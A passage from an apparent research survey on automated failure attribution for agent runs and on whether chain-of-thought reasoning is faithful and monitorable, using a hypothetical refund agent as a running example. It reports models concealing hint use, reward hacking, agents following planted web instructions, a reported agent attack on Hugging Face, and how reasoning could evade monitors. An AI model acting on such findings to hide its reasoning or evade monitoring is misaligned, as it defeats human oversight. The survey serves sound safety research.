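A developer can read the whole refund run in a few minutes. Runs of coding agents can exceed a hundred steps, and researchers have therefore tried to automate failure attribution, the search for the step in a failed trajectory that caused the failure. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, define this decisive step as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed:

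t* = min { t : step t is wrong, and correcting it turns failure into success }

The steps before t stay the same, and the run continues from the corrected step. In the faulty refund, blocking the mistaken payment would have saved the run. But the agent had earlier thought that the ticket was covered, and correcting that thought should have led it to refuse the claim. The thought is therefore decisive if thoughts count as steps in the log, but if the log contains no thoughts, the payment is the earliest error anyone can identify.

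The benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the decisive step as the one at which failure becomes inevitable. Suppose a second agent had the job of checking payments and let this one through. Under this definition, the checking agent would be responsible, because the system could still have recovered until then. The two definitions suggest different repairs, and people disagree even when they use the same one. Before discussing the unclear cases, the paper's annotators reached an agreement score of 0.64 on the decisive step and 0.72 on the responsible agent, where 1 is perfect agreement.

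The first benchmark for this task was Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It has 184 failed trajectories from multi-agent systems. The 126 from systems designed by software average about nine steps, and the 58 from systems designed by people average about 52. A diagnosing model has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. The original methods had the model read the whole run at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly choose which half contained the error.

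Early results were poor. Chen and colleagues report that a model that read the whole run named the right agent in 51 to 54 per cent of cases but the right step in only 12.5 to 13.5 per cent. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues repeated the three methods with GPT-4o on half of the runs. The best method found the right step in 22 per cent of the short runs and 14 per cent of the long ones. A random guess in a nine-step run would be right about 11 per cent of the time.

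### Why the first visible error is often the wrong one

Failed runs contain many errors that don't matter. For *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three people mark every local error in 50 failed runs. They found 381, more than seven per run, but only one per run was critical. The agents later repaired 62 per cent of the other errors. Another 7 per cent were never repaired but had no effect, as when an agent counted four search results as two but never used the number. A developer who stops at the first bad thought will often fix something the agent later corrected itself.

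An error's consequences can also look worse than the error. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe a run in which an agent made a harmless-looking click on the wrong link at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page and spent the following steps on obviously failing attempts to recover. Their method scores each step for signs of error, then passes part of the score back to the earlier steps on which it depends. It estimates these dependencies from attention, the weights a model gives to earlier text. For agents built on closed models, the attention weights have to come from a second, open model that reads the record, so they show how the second model connects the steps rather than how the agent did.

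Deng and colleagues trace dependencies in words instead. Their system, DeFA, first draws a graph of the run that links tool requests to their results and each piece of information to the later steps that use it. It then marks suspicious steps and builds a second graph of how each error began and spread. Finally, it gives a model this second graph and the relevant steps, and prompts it to choose the decisive step. In one Who&When run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. Another agent compared two rankings at step 16 but missed *Demon Slayer*, and at step 19 the agent system answered that the rankings shared five films when the correct number was six. DeFA connected the three steps, found the film in the table and chose step 16 as the decisive one.

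With GLM-5.2 as the diagnosing model, DeFA found the decisive step in 52.7 per cent of the Who&When runs and the responsible agent in 72.3 per cent. Without the two graphs, it found the step in 36.4 per cent. The best competing method reached 43.5 per cent. Other systems from 2026 are also far from reliable. *FALAT* (2026) reports 46.0 per cent on the short runs and 29.1 per cent on the long ones. DeFA's accuracy drops to 17.2 per cent on runs of 33 to 130 steps, which developers would most like to have diagnosed automatically.

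A developer may not need the exact step if the system points to the right part of the run. By that standard, DeFA's lead nearly disappears. GLM-5.2 came within three steps of the error in 71.7 per cent of runs with DeFA, compared with 68.5 per cent when it read the whole run at once. Both figures overstate how well the methods locate errors, because a window of three steps on either side covers most of a nine-step run. *FALAT* excludes short runs from such comparisons for that reason.

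TrajDebug, a system by Qi and colleagues, counts something as an error only if it can quote both the mistaken statement or action and the text that contradicts it. For the refund, it could quote "the ticket is covered" and "hotel: approved". It then checks whether the agent later corrected the mistake and whether the mistake affected the outcome, and chooses the critical error from those that affected it. A developer can check both quotations against the record. The system averaged 34.1 per cent across seven test sets, against 31.3 per cent for the best single model given the whole run. On coding runs, which averaged 120 steps, it found the critical step in 24.4 per cent.

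Imperfect diagnoses can still improve an agent. When Qi and colleagues turned TrajDebug's findings into guidance and ran the failed tasks again, success rose by 10.8 per cent on average. Deng and colleagues tested DeFA in a system that turns lessons from old runs into instructions for later ones. They replaced only its failure analysis with DeFA, and accuracy on new spreadsheet tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points. Because the original system already analysed failures, this gain is good evidence that better diagnosis helps, at least for spreadsheet tasks.

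All these methods start with a run that is known to have failed. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) objects that this leaves out actions that raise no explicit error. In its example, an agent skips the usual business rules and issues a refund because it remembers being praised for earlier refunds. The customer is satisfied and the software reports success, so nobody looks for the decisive step.

### Which parts of the record help

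The final answer alone is seldom enough to diagnose a failure. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026) examined 216 failed runs and found that the answer gave a complete diagnosis in 14 (6.5 per cent). In the other 202, the linked run records added information about the failure. This supports keeping a detailed log, but the comparison doesn't separate the agent's written reasoning from the rest of the log.

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the record from 220 failed runs and had an agent diagnose them. With the full record, the agent found the decisive step in 30 per cent of cases. This fell to 19 per cent without the inputs to each step, and to 17 per cent when the description of the system was also removed. The record still contained the outputs, including any reasoning the agents had written there. Chen and colleagues conclude that the most important thing missing from earlier benchmarks was the context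 of each decision, not reasoning text. For example, if an agent writes that a ticket is covered, that is hard to judge without the database entry it had just read.

TrajDebug's benchmark of 486 failed runs supports this. In its customer-service and coding runs, almost every critical error contradicted either the task instructions or something earlier in the run. Annotators placed about 60 per cent of the critical errors in the reasoning phase, rather than in planning, action or another phase, which suggests that thoughts are a good place to look. But the phase is where the mistake surfaces in the record, and the next action may reveal it too.

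In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) come closest to removing the agent's reasons. They generated artificial runs in which one component selects a valid reference to the wrong record, a later component updates that record, and a final check finds the mismatch. The refund agent would make a similar error if it picked the wrong claim number early on and then paid that claim without a technical fault. Zhu and Pu asked five language models to name the step that introduced the error.

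Given the full traces of 216 faulty runs, the five models named the faulty step in 34 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Zhu and Pu then kept only the fields with a direct, generic equivalent in OpenTelemetry. The models still recognised nearly every failed run, but they named the faulty step in at most 0.5 per cent of cases. When Zhu and Pu removed only the content of the decision from an otherwise complete trace, accuracy fell to zero for all five models.

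The test's design partly guarantees this last result. The faulty runs come in pairs that differ only in where the wrong reference enters, so removing the decision field makes the two records in a pair identical. The decision field is also a structured entry containing the reference that the component selected. It is closer to a tool argument than to a thought, and a developer could log it even for an agent that writes no reasoning.

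The same benchmark shows that automated diagnosis can be overconfident. When a detailed record fitted two origins equally well, the prompt told the models to say if the evidence was insufficient. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max still named a single origin every time, GPT-5.5 in 87.5 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5 per cent. Asking the models to rule out other explanations first reduced the rate to 39 per cent for GPT-5.5 and to zero for Claude Opus 5, but made no difference to the other two.

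Chen and colleagues removed inputs, Zhu and Pu removed a structured field, and Deng and colleagues removed parts of their own method. None of these experiments removed only the free-text thoughts from real trajectories and measured how much harder diagnosis became, so none isolates what the thoughts contribute to debugging.

A direct test would start with failed runs in which the agents wrote thoughts. Researchers would make a second copy of each record and delete the thoughts from it, including those repeated in the inputs to later steps. They could not rerun the agents without thoughts instead, because that would produce different failures. Developers or diagnosing models would then work from one copy or the other, and be scored on whether the repair they propose makes the agent succeed when it runs again. This would be fairer than scoring them on whether they find the decisive step, which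 may itself be a thought and therefore missing from the second copy.

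## The view that written reasoning is not a reliable explanation

Some researchers think it is a mistake to treat an agent's written thought as the reason for its action. A developer who finds "The manager approved the trip, so the ticket is covered" in the refund agent's log will probably read it as the reason for the payment. But the model produced the thought by the same process as the payment, and nothing in that process ensures that the thought matches the payment's actual cause. The agent might have paid because the employee called her claim urgent and still have written the same sentence.

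*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) sets three conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Its steps must be sound. The answer must depend on them, so that reversing a step would change the answer. The steps must also include every factor that influenced the answer, though they need not match the internal computation one to one. Barez and colleagues accept that chain-of-thought improves performance and helps people work with a model, but they object to treating it as sufficient evidence of how the model decides. They consider this use common, estimating that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain-of-thought presented it as a way to interpret the model.

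### Why the text and the computation can differ

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes information along many paths at once but writes one token after another. Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can therefore describe only part of that processing. They cite an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers found features in the network that work like a lookup table for sums of about that size, alongside features that calculate. When they asked the model how it had reached the answer, its reply described adding digit by digit and carrying. This description doesn't match what they found, but the model gave it after answering, so the mismatch is weaker evidence about reasoning that a model writes and then reads before answering.

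Training doesn't necessarily close the gap. Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers. For a question x, reasoning r and answer y, the expected reward is

Σ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) · R(y), summed over all r and y

The reward R depends only on the answer. If an accurate account and an invented one lead to the correct answer equally often, this training favours neither.

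Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want researchers to call such text "intermediate tokens" instead of reasoning or thinking. They agree that generating it improves answers, but deny that a reader can rely on its meaning. One of their examples is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a model that mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek gave the released version, R1, extra training to make the text readable, and according to Kambhampati and colleagues, accuracy fell. A log can therefore read well because the developer trained the model to write that way, whether or not the text explains the answer.

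They trained transformers on mazes, each paired with the steps of a standard search algorithm and the resulting path. This let them check every step the models later wrote. Whether the steps were valid was only loosely related to whether the path was correct. They then trained other models on mazes paired with the steps for different mazes. These models also solved new mazes with high accuracy, while models trained on a mixture of correct and swapped steps did worse. In a related experiment on question answering, pretrained Llama and Qwen models did better after training on incorrect reasoning with correct answers than after training on correct reasoning.

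*Beyond Semantics* (2025) concludes from similar results that it is unwise to rely on intermediate tokens for safety monitoring until someone shows that they correspond to internal computation. However, the researchers deliberately paired bad reasoning with good answers. Their results show that training can produce good answers without good reasoning, but not how far this has happened in the model behind a particular agent.

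Fluent text can also mislead the reader. Kambhampati and colleagues report a study in which people saw a model's answers to problems they could not check themselves. Those who also saw the reasoning or a summary of it trusted the answers more, whether or not the answers were correct, and accepted more wrong ones than those who saw only the answers. A developer who can rerun the agent has some protection against this, but an auditor who receives the agent's explanation without the approval database is in much the same position as the people in the study.

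Kambhampati and colleagues exclude tool calls and their results from this criticism because they have a meaning outside the model. Even on their view, the log entries for the approval lookup and the payment are still good evidence of what the agent did.

### Hint tests

The best-known evidence for the sceptical view comes from experiments that add something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, then check whether its reasoning mentions the addition. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the options in multiple-choice examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter even when it was wrong. Barez and colleagues recount that accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks, and that the models justified wrong answers in detail without mentioning the pattern.

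Later hint tests turn this into a rate. A researcher asks each question once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the answer moves to the hinted option, the researcher counts it as influenced and checks the reasoning:

mention rate = influenced answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all influenced answers

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and the hint moves 40 answers to the hinted option. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of these, the mention rate is 10/40, or 25 per cent. This rate excludes the other 160 questions. An auditor would also want to know how often the hint changed an answer without the reasoning mentioning it, which here is 30 answers out of 200, or 15 per cent. A model that rarely follows hints can have a low mention rate and still produce few of these unexplained changes.

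In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added six types of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA, two benchmarks of academic knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space probably doesn't explain the omissions.

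The researchers also tested whether reinforcement learning would raise the mention rate. Rewarding correct answers raised it modestly before it levelled off. In another experiment, they rewarded wrong answers that followed a hint. The model learned to use the hints, but Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that it mentioned them in less than 2 per cent of cases. This result matters more for debugging than the ordinary mention rates, because a developer would hope to discover faulty rewards from the reasoning. For example, if a company trained its refund agent to maximise customer satisfaction, the agent might learn to pay doubtful claims while still citing the travel policy in its thoughts.

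### Mention rates in newer models

Young repeated the hint test on 12 reasoning models, some from early 2026. All were open-weight, meaning that outside researchers can access their parameters. He used 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The five types that add text to the prompt influenced 10,276 answers, while the sixth, which reorders the options, influenced few. Overall, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of cases, from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not clearly acknowledge hints more often.

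| Type of hint | What the model reads | Influenced answers | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag labelled as the answer key contains this option | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
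| Unethical information | Someone obtained this option through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged hints about rule-breaking most often, and hints from an expert's opinion or their own supposed earlier answer least often. A refund agent is much more likely to encounter these last two kinds of influence, such as a director's comment on a claim or the record of a similar refund last month.

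These rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test. For DeepSeek-R1, Anthropic reported 39 per cent, Young found 74.8 per cent, and an earlier study by Chua and Evans found 59 per cent. Young suggests that his rate is higher because his hints were more explicit, his judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed since Anthropic tested it. When he judged the same answers with keyword rules and a panel of three other models instead of Claude Sonnet 4, which he used for his main results, the overall rate rose from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent. A developer comparing two models should therefore use the same hints and judge for both.

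Which text the reviewer can read also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 answers influenced by a hint, from 12 open-weight models. In 55.4 per cent of them, the thinking text acknowledged the hint but the visible answer did not. In 11.8 per cent, neither did. If a developer ran a hint test on a commercial model and the logged summary didn't mention the hint, it would be unclear whether the reasoning or the summarising model had left it out.

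The most relevant recent evidence for agents comes from Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, for instance that the user was politically conservative, and then asked a question on which people with different preferences would disagree. The information appeared in identical wording either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

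Gema and colleagues counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to adapt the answer to the user, a stricter requirement than mentioning the user's preference. All 15 models stated this decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Agents receive much of their information this way, as emails and database entries returned by tools. All the models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. A further instruction to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between user messages and tool results for only seven models, and sometimes only because the models disclosed the influence of the user's message less often.

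The comparison between the two routes is sound because the wording was the same in both. It is less certain that the user's preference caused each answer. Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the model took no firm position without the information, but a model that takes a side once given it may sometimes agree with the user for other reasons.

### Omissions and invented justifications

A hint test detects omissions. In the refund case, a thought might cite the policy and the approval but leave out a director's comment that influenced the decision, and every sentence in it could still be true. An invented justification contains something false, such as a statement that the manager approved the ticket.

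A model's written reasoning can omit what determined the answer and include steps that did not, sometimes in the same answer. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem given with a hint that the answer is 4. The model wrote a derivation with made-up arithmetic that ended in 4, and an analysis of its internal computation indicated that the hint, not the derivation, had determined the answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions models that used a hint and then denied that the question contained one. Barez and colleagues also describe a silent correction, in which a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without noting the change.

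It is harder to establish whether a model has any internal sign that its justification is bad. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined correct answers that rested on an illogical step, and had the models grade their own solutions in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, flagged a step as clearly illogical in all 13 of its solutions where a person had verified such an error. The paper takes results like this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their logical errors. But Claude also flagged 40 solutions in which nobody had verified such an error, so it may have been a harsh grader.

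An auditor needs different methods to find false statements and omissions. To find a false statement about the refund, the auditor can compare the thought with the rest of the log, as TrajDebug would. An omission leaves no contradiction in the log, so someone has to suspect the director's comment, remove it from the context and run the agent again.

### Intervention tests

Intervention tests change the reasoning instead of the question and check whether the answer changes too. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied four such tests to a model with 175 billion parameters. They cut the reasoning short, added a mistake to it, paraphrased it, or replaced it with rows of dots.

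In one question, 30 per cent of a fictional people own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2 per cent. The researchers then changed 24 per cent to 20 per cent in the model's written reasoning. The model continued from the altered sentence and calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, then chose 4.67 per cent. The question still contained the correct figure, so the model had followed its written reasoning rather than the question.

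Cutting the reasoning short shows how early a model settles on an answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, writing three sentences of reasoning for each, and then answers them again with some or all of that reasoning removed. With no reasoning, it repeats 40 of its original answers. With the first sentence, it repeats 50, and with the first two, 90. The reasoning therefore affected 60 answers, and most of the change came with the second sentence. If the model had repeated 98 answers without any reasoning, the text would have contributed almost nothing to its choices.

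Lanham and colleagues summarise such curves as a score that is 0 if shortening the reasoning never changes the answer and rises as more of the reasoning is needed to reach the same answer. The table shows four of their eight tasks.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
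| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Reasoning changed more than 60 per cent of the answers on AQuA and fewer than 10 per cent on the school science questions. On LogiQA, the model relied on its reasoning fairly often but gained only one point in accuracy, which shows that written reasoning can influence answers without improving them much.

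The other two tests found no support for some less obvious explanations. As in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, extra computation on rows of dots did not improve accuracy. Paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, which makes it unlikely that the model had hidden useful information in its choice of words. These results are for one model from 2023. Barez and colleagues cite later work in which specially trained models did benefit from meaningless filler.

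On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can often answer without writing out its reasoning. They also found that models relied less on their reasoning when addition problems were easier. Defenders of monitorability build on this point to argue that written reasoning is most informative on tasks a model can't do without it.

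Whether the answer changes is a rather coarse measure. *LIFT* (2025) uses a version that compares probabilities. For an answer a to a question q and reasoning steps r₁ to r_n, the score for step i is

s(i) = log p(a | q, r₁, …, r_n) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, r_i−1)

If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.6 after only the first reasoning step and 0.9 after the full reasoning, it will choose the same answer both times. The score for the second step, log(0.9/0.6) ≈ 0.41, is still positive because the remaining text made the answer more likely.

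A changed answer in an intervention test is good evidence that the model uses its written reasoning, but it can't show that the reasoning is complete. In the television example, the model would have followed its calculation just as closely if an unmentioned hint had led it to choose that calculation. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the text played no part either, because a network can have several routes to the same answer, and one may take over when a researcher blocks another. An altered step can also change the answer simply because it is so unlike the model's usual writing. *LIFT* therefore uses truncation, which adds no altered steps, as a separate check.

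*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts reasoning steps and measures the model's internal states to distinguish a real breakdown in reasoning from a superficial change in the output. It tests only problems that the model originally answered correctly. This is common in faithfulness research, but a developer investigating a faulty refund would most want to know whether the reasoning mattered in runs that failed.

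### The reply from Zaman and Srivastava

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Association for Computational Linguistics conference, 2026) that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. Any short text about a large computation has to leave things out. In their view, a hint test usefully measures whether a model's reasoning mentions a known influence, but reasoning that omits the hint may still describe steps that led to the answer.

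They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, two Llama and one Gemma. At least 80 per cent of the influenced answers failed the hint test. They then applied two other measures to these failures. When they replaced the reasoning with dots, the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings and in up to 60 per cent in one. They also altered a model's parameters to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time, and checked whether the answer it gave without written reasoning changed. With Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could test contained a step whose unlearning changed that answer. Many traces that fail the hint test therefore pass another test of faithfulness, although the proportion varies widely between models.

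Their strongest evidence separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. It can act directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. To measure both, they combined questions and reasoning from different runs. Let x be the question without the hint and c the reasoning written for it. Let x_h and c_h be the question with the hint and the reasoning written for that, and let p_h be the probability of the hinted answer. The two effects, averaged over many questions, are

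direct effect = p_h(x_h, c) − p_h(x, c)

indirect effect = p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c)

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer with probability 0.10 when its context contains neither the hint nor the reasoning the hint produced. Adding only the hint raises the probability to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Adding only the reasoning raises it to 0.35, an indirect effect of 0.25. Since the indirect effect is measured without the hint in the context, the reasoning must have carried some of the hint's influence.

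Zaman and Srivastava studied reasoning that never mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect differed from zero for all three models on every task. When the prompt gave the answer in a metadata tag, the direct effect was generally larger, which fits the model taking the answer from the tag and justifying it afterwards. They also found indirect effects in several settings with two larger models, but for Qwen-3-32B with the metadata hint the effect was negative, so the reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

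In the refund case, a director's comment might lead the agent to write that approval of a trip extends to the ticket, and this thought might lead it to pay. A developer could prevent the payment by correcting the thought, so the thought would be useful for debugging. But the reasoning wouldn't mention the comment, so an auditor couldn't tell from it whether the director had influenced the decision. The comment's indirect effect through the thought supports the claim that the text is more than a justification after the fact, but it doesn't make the omission less serious. Barez and colleagues draw a similar distinction between reasoning that has a causal effect on the answer and reasoning that is faithful.

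The evidence that omissions are mostly a matter of incompleteness is weaker. Zaman and Srivastava generated up to 128 answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k influenced answers would mention the hint. If c of n influenced answers mention it, this chance is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor's opinion as the hint, Gemma reached nearly 0.9 for k = 16. They see the rise as a sign that the model's reasoning involves the hint in every run but only sometimes names it.

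But the measure rises even if mentions occur at random. If 4 of 40 influenced answers mention the hint, a single answer has a 10 per cent chance of mentioning it, while a set of 16 of those answers has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one mention. Zaman and Srivastava respond that the measure hardly rose for the other two types of hint in the small models, but that would also happen if those models almost never mentioned such hints. They acknowledge that the measure can't distinguish between the two explanations for an individual question. The measure has another weakness for audits, because the log contains only the run that led to the payment, and it doesn't help the auditor if the agent would have mentioned the director's comment in a different run.

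Another problem is the accuracy of their judge, a language model that decided whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Checked against human labels, only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were correct, and it found only 31 per cent of the actual mentions. They repeated the first two measures on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all reasoning is faithful, and they recommend using several tests together. A developer who runs the refund agent on an open-weight model could follow this advice by removing the director's comment in one set of reruns and altering the thought about the ticket in another. With a closed commercial model, the developer can still remove the comment but can't alter encrypted reasoning. Even with full access, reruns show how the model tends to handle this claim. They are strong evidence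 about the original payment only if the results are consistent.

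## The view that written reasoning is informative when a task requires it

In tests by Lanham and colleagues, written reasoning changed most of a model's answers to algebra problems but very few of its answers to school science questions. A middle position between the two views builds on this difference. It holds that if a task is too hard for a model to do without writing, some of the work has to appear in the text, where a reviewer can learn from it. The text may have little to do with the answer when the task is easy.

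Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) set out this position in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They are 41 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and other organisations. They accept that chains of thought are incomplete, and cite some of the same hint tests as the sceptics, but they are mainly interested in monitoring. An automated monitor reads an agent's reasoning along with other records and flags suspicious behaviour for someone to block or review. The researchers argue that reasoning can be useful for this without being a full account of the computation. They expect useful text because some tasks force a model to write out its reasoning, and because models often do so when they don't have to.

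### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

A transformer is a stack of layers. For each token, a layer takes the results of the layer below, for that token and all earlier ones, and computes new results for the layer above. Information therefore moves up the stack and forward from earlier tokens to later ones. It can return to a lower layer only when the software uses the top layer's results to pick the next token and feeds that token into the bottom layer.

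This limits how many steps can build on one another. If a network has L layers, it can perform at most L successive steps before it produces its first token, however long the prompt is. If it writes T tokens of reasoning before its answer, the limit rises to

L · (T + 1)

A network with 100 layers can perform 100 successive steps if it answers immediately, and 50,100 if it first writes 500 tokens. Each layer can also do a lot of work in parallel, so this count doesn't measure how hard a problem the model can solve. It applies only to chains in which each step needs the result of the one before.

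The original refund decision takes two steps, comparing 140 with 120 and then checking what the manager approved. Suppose instead that the agent has to charge 300 claims to a department's budget in date order, using a second budget for any claim the first can't cover. Which budget the last claim goes to depends on the balance left by all the earlier ones. With enough claims, the model will run out of layers and have to write down intermediate balances, which a reviewer can recalculate.

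Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought to working memory. They argue that in practice models learn from their initial training on human writing to use words in roughly the normal way, though they acknowledge that a model could in principle give words private meanings that nobody else can decode. They use the term "externalized reasoning property" for the combined claim that, for sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory and people can understand it by default. The need to use the chain of thought follows from the architecture, but its readability is an observation about current models, and different training could change it.

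When a task requires written reasoning, some of the reasoning must appear in the text, but the model may do other relevant reasoning internally. Korbak and colleagues note that the text could contain only the harmless part. They leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They think harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as sabotage, probably do, but they expect some dangerous actions to need little reasoning.

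This second limit matters more to a company's auditor, because many costly mistakes are simple. An agent might have to plan in writing to divert money through a long series of small refunds, but not to pay for one train ticket based on a hotel approval. The necessity argument therefore gives the auditor no assurance about the thought that precedes the ticket payment.

The argument applies to all the text an agent generates, not just its thoughts. The agent could keep its running balance in the arguments of a tool call or in a file it rereads later. A developer who relies on this argument therefore has to log tool arguments and results as well as reasoning.

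### The tendency to write reasoning that a task does not require

Models often write out reasoning on tasks they could do without it. Korbak and colleagues think this text can be revealing because developers usually reward reasoning models for the final result, which gives the models no direct incentive to make their reasoning look good. The reasoning can therefore contain things the models have learned to keep out of their answers, such as an intention to break a rule. By contrast, when a developer prompts an ordinary chat model to reason step by step, the same incentive to appear helpful shapes both the reasoning and the rest of the output.

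Sceptics draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact, because such training doesn't favour accurate reasoning either. Researchers therefore have to test how often the text is informative.

Korbak and colleagues point to several cases in which written reasoning was informative. Models that exploited flaws in their tests wrote "Let's hack". An agent that followed instructions planted on a web page wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". If the refund agent wrote something similar about a claim form, the developer would know to look for planted instructions, whereas the payment record would show only an ordinary transfer. By reading the reasoning, researchers have also found faults in their own experiments, including bugs in the software around an agent.

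In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the open-source platform Hugging Face. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an independent investigation, said that the investigation would have been much harder without the agents' chains of thought, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). This is one investigator's judgement, but it is based on a real incident with a very large record.

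Korbak and colleagues consider monitoring that relies on this tendency useful but not generally robust, since a model that can do a task without writing out its reasoning may stop doing so. They also say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far came from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much from their tendency to do it anyway. For a reviewer, a log with nothing suspicious in it is good evidence that the agent complied with a rule if the agent could not have broken the rule without writing out its plan, but weak evidence if the agent merely tends to mention such plans.

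### Monitorability and faithfulness

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Faithfulness is how closely the reasoning matches what caused the action. Monitorability depends on what a reviewer wants to detect, so the same log can be good for one purpose and poor for another.

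Suppose a company's agent handles 10,000 refund claims and pays 100 of them without the required approval. In 60 of these cases, its reasoning contains a sentence such as "Only the hotel is approved, but I will pay for the ticket anyway". A monitor flags all 60, along with 10 correct refunds whose reasoning it misclassifies. The auditor can then find 60 of the 100 violations by checking 70 claims instead of searching all 10,000. The record is clearly useful, although the other 40 violations remain among the 9,930 unflagged claims.

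Suppose also that a director's comment caused 50 of the 60 flagged payments and that the reasoning never mentions it. Those 50 chains of thought would fail a hint test, but the monitor could still use them to detect that the agent paid without approval. They would be nearly useless to an auditor who wanted to know whether directors were influencing refunds.

Conversely, reasoning can be faithful and still not let a reviewer detect the violation. An agent's notes might include everything that determined its decision but be so long and disjointed that no reviewer finds the relevant line. Or the reasoning might be clear, but the provider might return only a summary that leaves out the admission.

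Korbak and colleagues criticise existing faithfulness tests on similar grounds. Most use simple question answering, and they don't separate what a model has to write from what it tends to write. Two groups addressed this in 2025 by making the hidden influence harder to use. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind repeated earlier experiments but changed the unwanted behaviour so that the model could not manage it without written steps. The steps then appeared in the reasoning, where a monitor could find them. The models could learn to conceal their intentions, but only with substantial help.

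METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI agents, made a similar change to Anthropic's hint test in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. When a hint required substantial reasoning to use, the models nearly always wrote that reasoning out. Even with easy hints, a second model could usually tell from the reasoning whether the first had used the hint, including when the text did not openly acknowledge it. The two concepts therefore differ in practice, because a chain of thought that fails a faithfulness test can still contain the information a monitor needs.

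Both studies support the necessity argument when the unwanted behaviour is difficult. Their findings don't apply to the director's comment, which the refund agent can easily follow. They also tested models from 2025, and tasks that required written steps then may no longer require them.

### How training and architecture can make reasoning less readable

Korbak and colleagues call monitorability fragile, because it depends on how developers currently train and build models. One threat is training that scores the reasoning itself. With a reward R for the answer y, as before, and an additional score S for the reasoning r, the model learns to maximise the average of

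R(y) + λ · S(r)

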